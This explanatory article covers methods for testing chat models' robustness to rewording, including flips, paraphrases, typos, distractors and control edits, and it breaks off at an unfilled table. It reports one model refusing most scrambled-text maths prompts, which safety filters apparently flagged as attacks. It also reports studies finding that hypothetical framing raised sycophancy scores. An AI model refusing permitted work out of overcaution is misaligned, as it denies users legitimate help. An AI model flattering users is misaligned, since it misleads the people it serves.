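# Testing and comparing chat models with adversarial wording changes

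## What a wording test measures

A chat model is a computer program that replies to text, such as a question. People phrase the same question in many ways, and a model that answers one phrasing correctly may get another wrong. Researchers therefore deliberately reword test questions and compare the answers. This lets them compare models and learn how robust each one is, meaning how well it keeps answering correctly when the wording changes.

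The table illustrates the method with a small arithmetic problem, shown in its original form and after four wording changes. A wording change is any edit to the text of a question, from a typo to an added sentence. In the problem, a bakery packs rolls in bags of 6, and Mira buys 4 bags and gives 5 rolls to her neighbour. Four bags hold 24 rolls, so Mira has 19 left.

| Version | Text | Right answer |
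|---|---|---|
| Original | A bakery packs rolls in bags of 6. Mira buys 4 bags and gives 5 rolls to her neighbour. How many rolls does Mira have left? | 19 |
| Reworded | Mira gets 4 bags of rolls from a bakery that puts 6 in every bag. After she hands 5 rolls to her neighbour, how many does Mira still have? | 19 |
| With typos | A bakrey packs rolls in bags of 6. Mira buys 4 bags and gvies 5 rolls to her neighbuor. How many rolls does Mira have left? | 19 |
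| With a distractor | A bakery, which opened 12 years ago, packs rolls in bags of 6. Mira buys 4 bags and gives 5 rolls to her neighbour. How many rolls does Mira have left? | 19 |
| With a control edit | A bakery packs rolls in bags of 6. Mira buys 4 bags and gives all but 5 rolls to her neighbour. How many rolls does Mira have left? | 5 |

The rewording, the typos and the distractor are all meaning-preserving changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for sensitivity to wording, defines these as changes that do not alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. A distractor is an added detail with no bearing on the correct answer. Here it is the bakery's age, a number that a careless solver might add or subtract. A control edit changes the correct answer, so testers use it to check that a model still takes in the details. In this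 case, two extra words change the answer from 19 to 5.

### From question to answer

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

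The setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ and temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose that when the model reaches its answer about the rolls, the only possible tokens are "19" and "29", and "19" scores 2 higher. The model then writes "19" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. So at a temperature of 1, the model gives the wrong answer roughly one time in eight even though the right one scores clearly higher.

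Lowering the temperature to 0 may not make a model's output fully repeatable. *Temperature*, a help page from the model vendor Cohere, says that 0 always yields the same output, but Real Python warns that even 0 does not make results fully deterministic. It is safer to assume the warning is right, since that requires only some repeat runs. Many current models do not let testers choose 0 at all. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched reasoning off, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra.

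Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI says its reasoning models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before they reply. The levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a tester who compares those two models at their default settings is also comparing two effort levels.

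### Counting flips

Suppose a model correctly answers 19 to the original problem but answers 31 to the version with the distractor, because it added the bakery's 12 years to the right result. This is a flip, which means that the answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the wording changes. The control edit changes the correct answer to 5, so a model that answers 19 to the original and 5 to the control edit has not flipped, even though its answer changed. A model that answers 19 to both has flipped, because 19 is wrong for the control edit.

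One flip proves little, because the answer might also have changed if the tester had repeated the original question. The amount of flipping under such repetition is the noise floor. Testers therefore use many questions. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems like Mira's in their original wording, for a baseline accuracy of 90%. The tester then adds a distractor to each problem, and the model gets 6 of those 90 wrong and 4 of the other 10 right. Accuracy falls by only two points, to 88%, but ten answers have flipped. The flip rate, the share of questions whose answers flip, is 10% of all questions, or 6.7% (6 out of 90) of those the model first answered correctly. Both figures are legitimate, but readers can't interpret either one unless the tester states the denominator.

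Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions and saw little change in the overall accuracy of leading models, even though individual answers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Even meaningless pseudo-words, made by combining characters at random, markedly shifted a model's predictions on a small fraction of questions, worsening some results and improving others.

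### When an answer should stay and when it should move

Every wording test is based on the expectations that an answer should stay the same when the meaning stays the same, and that it should change when the meaning changes in a way that matters. Researchers often trace the modern form of both to CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The group took the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, in which a programmer who does not know a program's correct output can still check whether its outputs on related inputs relate as they should. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x.

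CheckList's invariance tests make a change that doesn't affect the right label and check whether the prediction stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on a reading-comprehension model, a version of the early language model BERT that scored 93.2 out of 100 on its usual benchmark. The model failed in 11.6% of cases when they swapped two neighbouring letters in the question, and in 9.8% when they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. Invariance tests need no answer key, so they could run others on unlabelled tweets. But an invariance test also counts a wrong answer that becomes right as a failure. Counting flips separates answers that became right from those that became wrong, though it requires a key.

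CheckList's directional tests cover the second expectation. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that a program for rating sentiment did not rate the tweets as more positive. Google's commercial service at the time failed in 34.6% of cases. A control edit works on the same principle but is stricter, because the tester specifies the exact new answer.

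Without this second check, a program that prints "19" whatever the input would pass every invariance test on Mira's rolls. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found something close to this in six models of that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They edited 50 programming problems in successive steps. When they deleted 90% of the words but kept the descriptive name of the function, the models' programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. When they instead swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs departed from the original solution. If anything, the 54% is too high, because they counted a program as adapted when it failed the original tests, and a program that is merely broken fails them too. A tester who had run only the deletions would have called these six models very robust. Current models may well do better.

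### Average and worst case

"Robust" has two meanings, and a model can score differently on each. Average robustness is about how often ordinary variation in wording causes errors, while worst-case robustness is about whether a determined search can find an error. This difference came up early in image recognition research. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) set out to explain why classifiers that could be fooled by carefully chosen changes were fairly robust to random noise.

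The two can differ widely. Suppose each rewording of Mira's problem has a 2% chance of drawing a wrong answer, independently of the others. Someone who tries one rewording has a 2% chance of finding an error, but this rises to 33% with 20 rewordings and 98% with 200. Real errors are not independent. They cluster on certain questions, which lowers these figures, while a tester who learns from each attempt raises them. A worst-case result should therefore be reported with its search budget, meaning how many wordings the tester was prepared to try or how much money they were prepared to spend.

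Romanou and colleagues measured roughly the average case on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They applied each kind of change to all the questions rather than searching for the wording that would break a particular one. Typos and other word-level damage lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7. These figures are for the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may lose less at higher effort. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) instead treated the worst result among several equivalent wordings as the lower bound on performance. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, the worst result was 9.38%, 45 points below the best. The study found no easy way to identify the worst wording in advance.

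Whether average or worst-case robustness matters more depends on who is testing the model. A company buying one for its help desk needs to measure average robustness on the typos and rambling sentences that its own customers write. It should also look at flips as well as total accuracy, because a newly correct answer for one customer doesn't help another whose answer became wrong. A safety tester needs to measure the worst case, because an opponent will keep trying. Ribeiro and colleagues list "worst-case security issues" among the things CheckList cannot be used for without further work. A company also needs to test the worst case if its customers stand to gain from a wrong answer, such as one about whether a refund is due, because some of them will search for one.

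A benchmark designer wants to know whether the scores and the ranking of the models depend on the test's phrasing. The ranking often does. Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. An earlier study of 20 models and 39 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), also found that paraphrases changed both scores and rankings. A designer can run a modest check before publication. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living subject or to an object, used one model to rewrite each of 285 questions once and two others to vet the rewrites. It found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models on the 262 matched pairs. The paper adds that this "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect". One rewrite per question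 samples the average case but does not test the worst case.

### Three readings of a flip

When rewording a prompt flips a model's answer, researchers have taken this to show that the model is unreliable in use, that an attacker could exploit it, or that it matches patterns instead of reasoning. The same flip can suggest all three conclusions, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

The most modest of these claims is that a model is unreliable in use. To support it, a tester needs wording changes that resemble what users type, in roughly the same proportions, and a flip rate clearly above the noise floor. The tester does not need to know what causes the flips. The pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used are good for detecting instability, but few customers write that way, so the resulting flip rate does not estimate how often a customer will get a wrong answer.

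An exploitable weakness may be serious even if it is very rare in ordinary use. To establish one, the tester has to show that someone could find the wording without more effort than the attack is worth, that it works repeatedly, and that it works on the system under attack, to which the attacker may have only limited access. A flip that a tester found once among thousands of random typos meets none of these conditions. But a low average flip rate is weak reassurance, as the 2% example shows.

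The claim about pattern matching is that, internally, the model recognises a familiar type of problem and reproduces its usual solution without working from the text in front of it. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes the suspicion that models have "learned the data rather than the task". Researchers dispute how far flips support this claim, partly because the answer the tester assumed was no longer right for some of the changed questions. A flip rate alone cannot settle the matter, since careful people also make mistakes when a text is messy. Better evidence comes from errors that can be predicted in advance by assuming the model takes this shortcut. In one case, Ismailov and Asanova started with a task that asked for the number of segments in a string, where each segment was a run of non-space characters. They replaced "characters" with terms as remote as "phonemes",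 the sound units of speech, and all six models still split the text at its spaces. Mira's rolls allow the same kind of check. A model that recognised the usual problem and skipped the words "all but" would answer 19 to the control edit. No such shortcut explains an answer of 17 to the version with typos, which could be an ordinary mistake.

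## Rewordings that should not change the answer, and edits that should

What a tester can learn from a flip depends on the edit that produced it, so the tester has to choose the edits before counting flips. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) presents a free software library from IBM Research that offers 68 edits in 11 families. Most of the edits that suit ordinary questions fall into six kinds. The table gives an example of each from the problem about Mira's rolls, where the right answer stays 19.

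| Kind of change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | How mnay rolls doesMira have left? | Whether the model recovers words that a person would still recognise |
| Formatting | Each sentence on its own line, with a dash in front | Whether layout matters when the words stay the same |
| Synonyms | How many buns does Mira have remaining? | Whether the answer depends on particular words |
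| Sentence structure | Mira gives her neighbour 5 rolls. | Whether the answer depends on the order of the words |
| Free paraphrase | Mira comes home with 4 bags of 6 rolls, and 5 of the rolls go to her neighbour. How many are still hers? | Whether the model copes with several changes at once |
| Tone and framing | I'm really worried about getting this wrong. How many rolls does Mira have left? | Whether the answer depends on how the user comes across |

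### Typos, spacing and layout

A typo can disrupt a model because the software splits the misspelt word into unusual tokens. Testers can scatter errors at random or copy the ones people make, such as hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter or missing a space. Tran's library offers both, and the realistic kind suits a company that wants to know how its customers will fare. Either kind can accidentally change the question. If the 6 in Mira's problem becomes a 7, the next key along, she has 23 rolls left, so a model that answers 23 is correct. Testers should therefore keep typos out of numbers, names and short words such as "not". Tran's tool for deleting common words leaves negations and logical words in place.

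Tran also swapped words that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there", in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Around fifty answers changed on each model, but accuracy barely changed because the swaps corrected some answers and made others wrong.

Formatting edits break lines, turn spaces into tabs, change list markers or put blank lines around the text. They don't change the words, so they are the easiest edits to defend as preserving meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts still meant the same as the originals. It accepted all the formatting edits but only 74% of the word-level ones, which include typos and synonyms. Tran used just six texts, so these figures are a rough guide.

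A formatting change can still alter the question when the layout carries meaning. Python programs depend on their indentation, and "10²" may turn into "102" when someone pastes it as plain text. A new layout may also lead the model to format its reply differently, so that the grading program misses a correct answer. A tester who finds a large formatting effect should read some of the failed replies before attributing the effect to the model.

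In the best-known result on formatting, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr, 2024) found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). That was the largest swing, not a typical one, and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Still, it made testing a model with a single prompt layout hard to defend.

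In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested much more extreme layout changes, applying 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. One transformation reversed the word order, another ran the text back and forth across a grid, and another interleaved the letters of two problems. The prompt explained how to undo any transformation that needed decoding. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

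These results have limited relevance to ordinary rewording, because the model must decode the text before it can start on the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked along the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference comes from the decoding. The refusals matter for other tests too, because a tester who counts them as wrong answers would conclude that Claude 4.6 Opus reasons badly about reworded problems, when in most cases it had not attempted them.

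### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, asked which disturbs models more, new words or a new sentence structure. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks:

- MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
- SQuAD asks for a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and they used 1,000 of its questions.
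- AMEGA has 135 open questions about clinical cases, which a language model marks against medical guidelines.

Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, made the synonym version by replacing words throughout each item, with instructions to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. For the structural version, a grammar program first identified the parts of each main clause, such as its subject and object. Where one of eight rules applied, the language model then rearranged the clause, for example from active to passive, and kept the wording. All 23 models answered the original and both altered versions at temperature 0. The table shows how far scores fell on average.

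| Benchmark and measure | Fall with synonyms | Fall with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer (F1), in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The synonyms also lowered scores more consistently. Using exact match as the SQuAD score, they lowered the score in 68 of the 69 pairings of a model with a benchmark, while the structural changes lowered it in 61. The structural changes left two AMEGA scores unchanged and slightly raised five other AMEGA scores and one MMLU score.

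Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. That may be right, but the synonym edits were also stronger than the structural ones. They replaced words throughout the item, including the answer options, while the structural rules changed only some main clauses. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym edit changed the right option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might hesitate too, because the question tests whether someone knows the name of a theory and the edit removed that name.

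On SQuAD, where Kostić and colleagues protected the answer phrase in the passage, the two edits reduced performance by similar amounts. This fits the suspicion that lost technical terms account for part of the large fall on MMLU, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. Replacing only everyday words in the MMLU questions, and leaving the answer options unchanged, would help test this. Testers can avoid losing such terms by giving the program that generates synonyms a list of words it must not change, then checking that those words are unchanged in the output.

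The study also found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. Low starting scores explain part of the MMLU pattern. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to drop and fell by 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120b started at 86.1% and fell by 9.7 points.

Changing a sentence's structure can also change its meaning. "Every child read a book" can mean that each child read a different book, whereas "A book was read by every child" suggests that they all read the same one.

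### Free paraphrases

A free paraphrase changes both the words and the structure, which comes closest to how different people ask the same thing, but it gives the tester the least control. Suppose Mira gives away 3 rolls instead of 5, and a paraphrase reads "Mira buys 4 bags of rolls and gives 3 of them to her neighbour." She has 21 rolls left if "them" means rolls and 6 if it means bags. An automatic check may miss such errors. The judge in Tran's test approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

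Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, sometimes with a hint about structure or a tone to adopt. They discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same information, and a second program checked whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other. Five people also compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic result in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

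Thirteen models answered the surviving paraphrases, with settings meant to remove randomness from their answers. The results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, depend heavily on the counting method. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| GPT-4.1, share of questions | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 76.3% | 38.3% |
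| Right on average over all wordings | 73.7% | 37.4% |
| Right on every wording | 58.5% | 25.0% |
| Right on at least one wording | 85.7% | 49.2% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but requiring the model to be right on every wording removed about a quarter of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and a third on SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues also compared the original answer to each question with a majority vote over its wordings. On TruthfulQA, 5.8% of the questions that GPT-4.1 originally got right were no longer right under the vote, and 13.5% of the rest became right. These changes affected about 4.4% and 3.2% of all questions, which gives a flip rate of about 7.6%, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

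The share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording falls as the tester adds paraphrases. A model with a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would get all of nine wordings right only 63% of the time. A study with twenty paraphrases per question would therefore report a lower figure than a study with five, even for the same model. Asking the original wording the same number of times would show how much of the fall occurs without any change in wording.

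Faulty paraphrases also affect this measure more than they affect the average. If 2% of all paraphrases changed the question's meaning and each question had eight paraphrases, about 15% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

Faghih and colleagues tested how much such drift mattered on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, by keeping only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. They concluded that the pattern of instability stayed the same, and for weaker models it did. With GPT-3.5, the majority vote disagreed with the original result on 12.7% of questions before the stricter check and 12.8% after it. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model makes few mistakes of its own, bad paraphrases can account for much of the apparent instability.

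### Tone, framing and tests of behaviour

A tester can also change how the user comes across. Faghih and colleagues asked for formal, casual, polite, confident and supportive versions, among others, but pooled them with the plain paraphrases, so their results do not isolate the effect of tone. Tran's library can add an urgent opening sentence or rewrite a question in the style of a lawyer or a child.

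Mira has 19 rolls left no matter how anxious the user sounds. For many other questions, tone is part of the message. A frightened person asking about a double dose of medicine needs a different reply from a pharmacy student asking the same question. The judge in Tran's test often decided that an added persona or emotional opening had changed the message, and Tran considers that reasonable. Tone edits are therefore safest on questions with a single short answer.

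The problem is harder when the "answer" is a behaviour. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance whether it stays honest or avoids flattering the user. They often have no answer key, and another model usually scores the replies. In a five-day exploratory project in mid-2026, researchers examined how far rewording shifts such scores. They tested 14 models on three evaluations, one each for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made 26 variations of each prompt and ran each variation four times. They also ran each original 20 times to measure how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

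On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score moved more when the wording changed than when the same prompt ran again, but this was less clear on the other two tests. Overall, deeper changes did not have larger effects and more capable models were not steadier, although the researchers had expected both. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy scores, especially in the less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. Seven original prompts across the three tests are enough to show that wording sometimes matters, but not how much it matters in general.

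A hypothetical framing may not preserve the meaning either. Someone who asks about an imaginary business plan has less at stake than someone about to invest their savings, so a more encouraging reply may suit the first person. Before using such an edit, the tester has to decide whether the model's behaviour should stay the same and write down why. Otherwise, the tester could call any shift a fault after seeing the results.

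### Edits that should change the answer

A model scores well on all these tests by keeping its answer the same, so the tester also needs control edits, which change the correct answer. Suppose one model keeps the right answer on 98 of 100 rewordings but finds the new answer on only 60 of 100 control edits, while a second model manages 94 and 92. The first model would look better on the rewordings alone, although it more often misses details that change the answer.

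A good control edit changes one detail and leaves the problem about as hard as the original, and the tester works out the new answer from scratch. In Mira's problem, "gives 5 rolls to her neighbour" can become "gets 5 rolls from her neighbour", which changes the answer from 19 to 29. Recording the wrong answers as well as counting them is useful, since 19 would suggest that the model missed the change and 28 would suggest an arithmetic slip.

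Ismailov and Asanova's study of programming problems shows what can go wrong without these precautions. In the study, 54% of programs departed from the original solution after a pivotal word changed, but that figure is an average over as many as ten successive swaps in the same problem. By the tenth swap, more than 70% of programs from most models had departed, so the average overstates how often models reacted to the first changed word.

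The grading makes the figure even less reliable. A program that failed the original tests counted as adapted, but the models had already failed roughly 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The grading can also err in the other direction, because a language model chose the swaps and some may have left the original solution correct. A program that rightly stayed the same would then count as failing to adapt. Removing both errors would require new tests for each edited problem.

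Their most useful finding concerns the descriptive function name in each problem, which the edits left in place and which often gives away the task. When they replaced it with a neutral name, the share of programs that differed from the original after a word swap rose from 54% to 66%. With 90% of the text deleted, the same change lowered the share that still passed the original tests from 85% to 65%. Much of the apparent robustness to missing text therefore came from the name. Descriptive names also make some of the control edits unfair. If the text asks for the smallest value but the function is still called "findMax", the question contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name has not simply failed to read the text.

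Reasoning models were no better at detecting the changes. With neutral function names, the three reasoning models still gave the original solution after a word swap 1.6 points more often than their ordinary counterparts, a difference that could be chance. When the edit replaced a common word with obscure jargon, the difference was 4 points and statistically significant. The models date from 2025, and the result may not hold for their successors.

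### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Control edits are most informative when the original question was probably in the model's training data. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If an edit gives the boat room for all three, one crossing is enough. A model that still lists seven has given the solution to the original puzzle.

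*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) provided some of the early evidence, using a short, little-known puzzle called Alice in Wonderland. The puzzle gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The solver has to count Alice herself, so if she has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, the answer is 7. Nezhurina and colleagues changed only the two numbers, which changes the answer but not the method or difficulty.

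GPT-4 answered one of the four versions correctly almost every time and another almost never, across 60 attempts at each. Simpler questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, did not produce such swings. The failures were therefore not caused by an inability to read the text, follow family relations or add small numbers.

Since the puzzle was new, those failures cannot show that GPT-4 was repeating a memorised answer. Evidence about memorisation came after Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the next month, solved the published versions almost perfectly but did much worse on a closely related puzzle that was not yet public. To test whether leaked questions could cause this gap, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost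 0 to almost 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but it still did poorly on the related one. A leak could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment does not show that one occurred.

Reasoning models did better but were not fully stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 58.8% on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends instead of siblings. Results for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the puzzles share one basic structure, so the results are evidence of a weakness in that generation on a narrow type of problem.

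*MATH-Perturb* (2025) introduced a distinction between simple perturbations, which alter a mathematics problem but leave the method of solution intact, and hard perturbations, which make the original method fail. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the benchmark applies both to the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For Mira's rolls, a simple perturbation would put 7 rolls in each bag. A hard one would ask how many bags she must buy to have at least 30 rolls left after giving 5 away. She would need 35 rolls, so the solution is to divide by 6 and round up to 6 bags, instead of multiplying and subtracting as before.

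A model that passes the simple version of a problem and fails the hard one may have memorised a method, or it may just find the new problem harder. The model's working can help to show which. Memorisation is the more likely explanation if the model applies the old method to the new problem, while difficulty is more likely if it chooses a suitable method and then makes an error.

Models from 2026 still show signs of the same weakness. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on what it calls riddle riddles, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the riddle riddles. Overall scores varied widely, from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did reason more literally on the riddle riddles than on the genuine ones.

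To check for memorisation, the study gave models the first 40% of each genuine riddle. Some models completed as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word, which is strong evidence that they had memorised them. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence that they answered from memory, because a more capable model may both remember more and reason better.

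Rewording can also test whether a model has memorized questions, without changing their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 MMLU questions twice, once in entirely different words and once with descriptions in place of key names. If a model depends on having seen a question before, its accuracy should fall on both versions. A fall on the plain paraphrase is clearer evidence of memorization, because the version with descriptions also requires the model to work out who or what the question is about.

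Even that fall has other possible causes. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail a question in its published wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the benchmark cannot explain. If memory of the exact wording were the main cause, losses should clearly outnumber such gains, but for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA the gains were nearly as common.

Another approach is to delete information so that some answers become impossible to work out. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When some examples were removed, three frontier models still gave some answers that could not have come from the remaining ones. The models may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from patterns in better-known languages. To separate these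 explanations, the study suggests writing new puzzles in extinct languages, for which no model could have seen a published solution.

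## Adding irrelevant or misleading details

The edits described so far reword, replace or delete parts of a question. Adding a distractor, such as the age of Mira's bakery, leaves every original word in place, so if the model then fails, the cause can't be an odd synonym or a lost technical term.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to passages from SQuAD that resembled the question but concerned something else and contained a plausible wrong answer. The average score of sixteen models of the time fell from 75 to 36 out of 100. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and accuracy again fell sharply.

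Shi and colleagues also found that models did better when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant information. This instruction is easy to add, but it tells the model that the question may contain irrelevant details, and ordinary users don't give that warning. A tester who tries it should use the same instruction with the original questions and with control edits, since it might cause a model to skip a detail that matters.

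### Choosing what to add

Shi and colleagues varied the topic of the added sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers. The table shows similar variations for Mira's problem. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest as constant as possible.

| Choice | One version | Other version | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The bakery has a green door. | The Nile flows north. | Whether a detail is harder to set aside when it fits the story |
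| Number | The bakery opened 12 years ago. | The bakery opened many years ago. | Whether the model works a spare number into its calculation |
| Name | Mira owns 3 umbrellas. | Tomas owns 3 umbrellas. | Whether a shared name ties the detail to the question |
| Length | One sentence about the bakery | Ten sentences about the bakery | Whether the amount of extra text matters |
| Position | Just before the question | Just after the question | Whether the place of the detail matters |

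Five choices with two options each give 32 possible distractors, so 100 questions would need 3,200 answers with each prompt run only once. A tester with less money can pick one standard distractor and change a single feature at a time, which takes six versions of each question. However, this design would not show whether a number misleads a model only when the sentence is also on topic.

The length of the added text is the hardest feature to isolate. A longer passage, such as ten sentences about a bakery, usually contains more names and numbers, so the tester has to write it without any. Position is also hard to isolate, because a model may reasonably read a sentence placed after the question as a further condition.

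The bakery's 12 years work well as a distractor because the wrong answers they lead to, 31 and 7, are unlikely to come from another mistake. The number 5 would be a poor choice because adding it to 19 gives 24, which is also what a model would answer if it ignored the rolls Mira gave away.

On-topic details are the most realistic, but they are also the easiest to get wrong because they can change the correct answer. "The bakery puts a free roll in every bag" looks like background, but it changes the answer to 23. The mathematics benchmark GSM-NoOp relies on details that seem relevant to the calculation, which carry more of this risk than a stray remark about cats. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that do clinical work, has written rules to prevent such changes. Its distractors may add other illnesses, earlier medicines or laboratory results that fit the case, but no new contraindication,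 threshold or qualifier that could alter the core decision.

A distractor can also suggest a calculation without containing a number, as in "Mira bought more bags than her brother." *Consistency of LLMs to Comparative Statements in Mathematical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests superfluous comparisons like this. The motive is that students' writing often contains redundant remarks, which a tutoring program has to handle.

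### Building distractors from a graph

Handwritten distractors differ in ways their writers didn't intend. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided much of this by having a program generate both the problems and the distractors. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem in four steps:

1. The program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. No chain of arrows leads back to its start, so no quantity depends on itself.
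2. It puts the quantities in an order in which each one comes after those it depends on, and picks out the ones needed for the answer. These form the solution path.
3. It attaches distractor nodes. Some are plain numbers, while others depend on quantities already in the graph. No arrow runs from a distractor into the solution path, so the path and its answer stay as they were.
4. It turns the graph into sentences from templates, mixes the distractors in with the relevant sentences and asks for the last quantity on the path.

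The problem below has the same structure as an example in the paper, but with simpler names. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using only their remainders after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1.

> The number of rolls is 3. The number of tarts is 4. The number of buns is 1 more than the number of rolls. The number of pies is the sum of the rolls, buns and cakes. The number of cakes is 4 times the number of buns. How many cakes are there?

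The solution path runs from rolls to buns to cakes. There are 3 rolls, so there are 3 + 1 = 4 buns and 4 × 4 = 16 cakes, which counts as 1. The tarts are a distractor with a fixed value. The pies are a distractor that depends on the whole path (3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which counts as 3), but nothing on the path depends on them. The answer would still be 1 if the sentences about tarts and pies were deleted, or if the 4 tarts were changed to 2.

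Because the program has the path, it can check how a model reached its answer. Each reply gets three all-or-nothing scores. The answer score checks only the final number. The path score requires the model to use every quantity it needs and no others, even if it calculates their values incorrectly. The step score also requires all the arithmetic to be right.

| Model's working | Answer | Path | Steps |
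|---|---|---|---|
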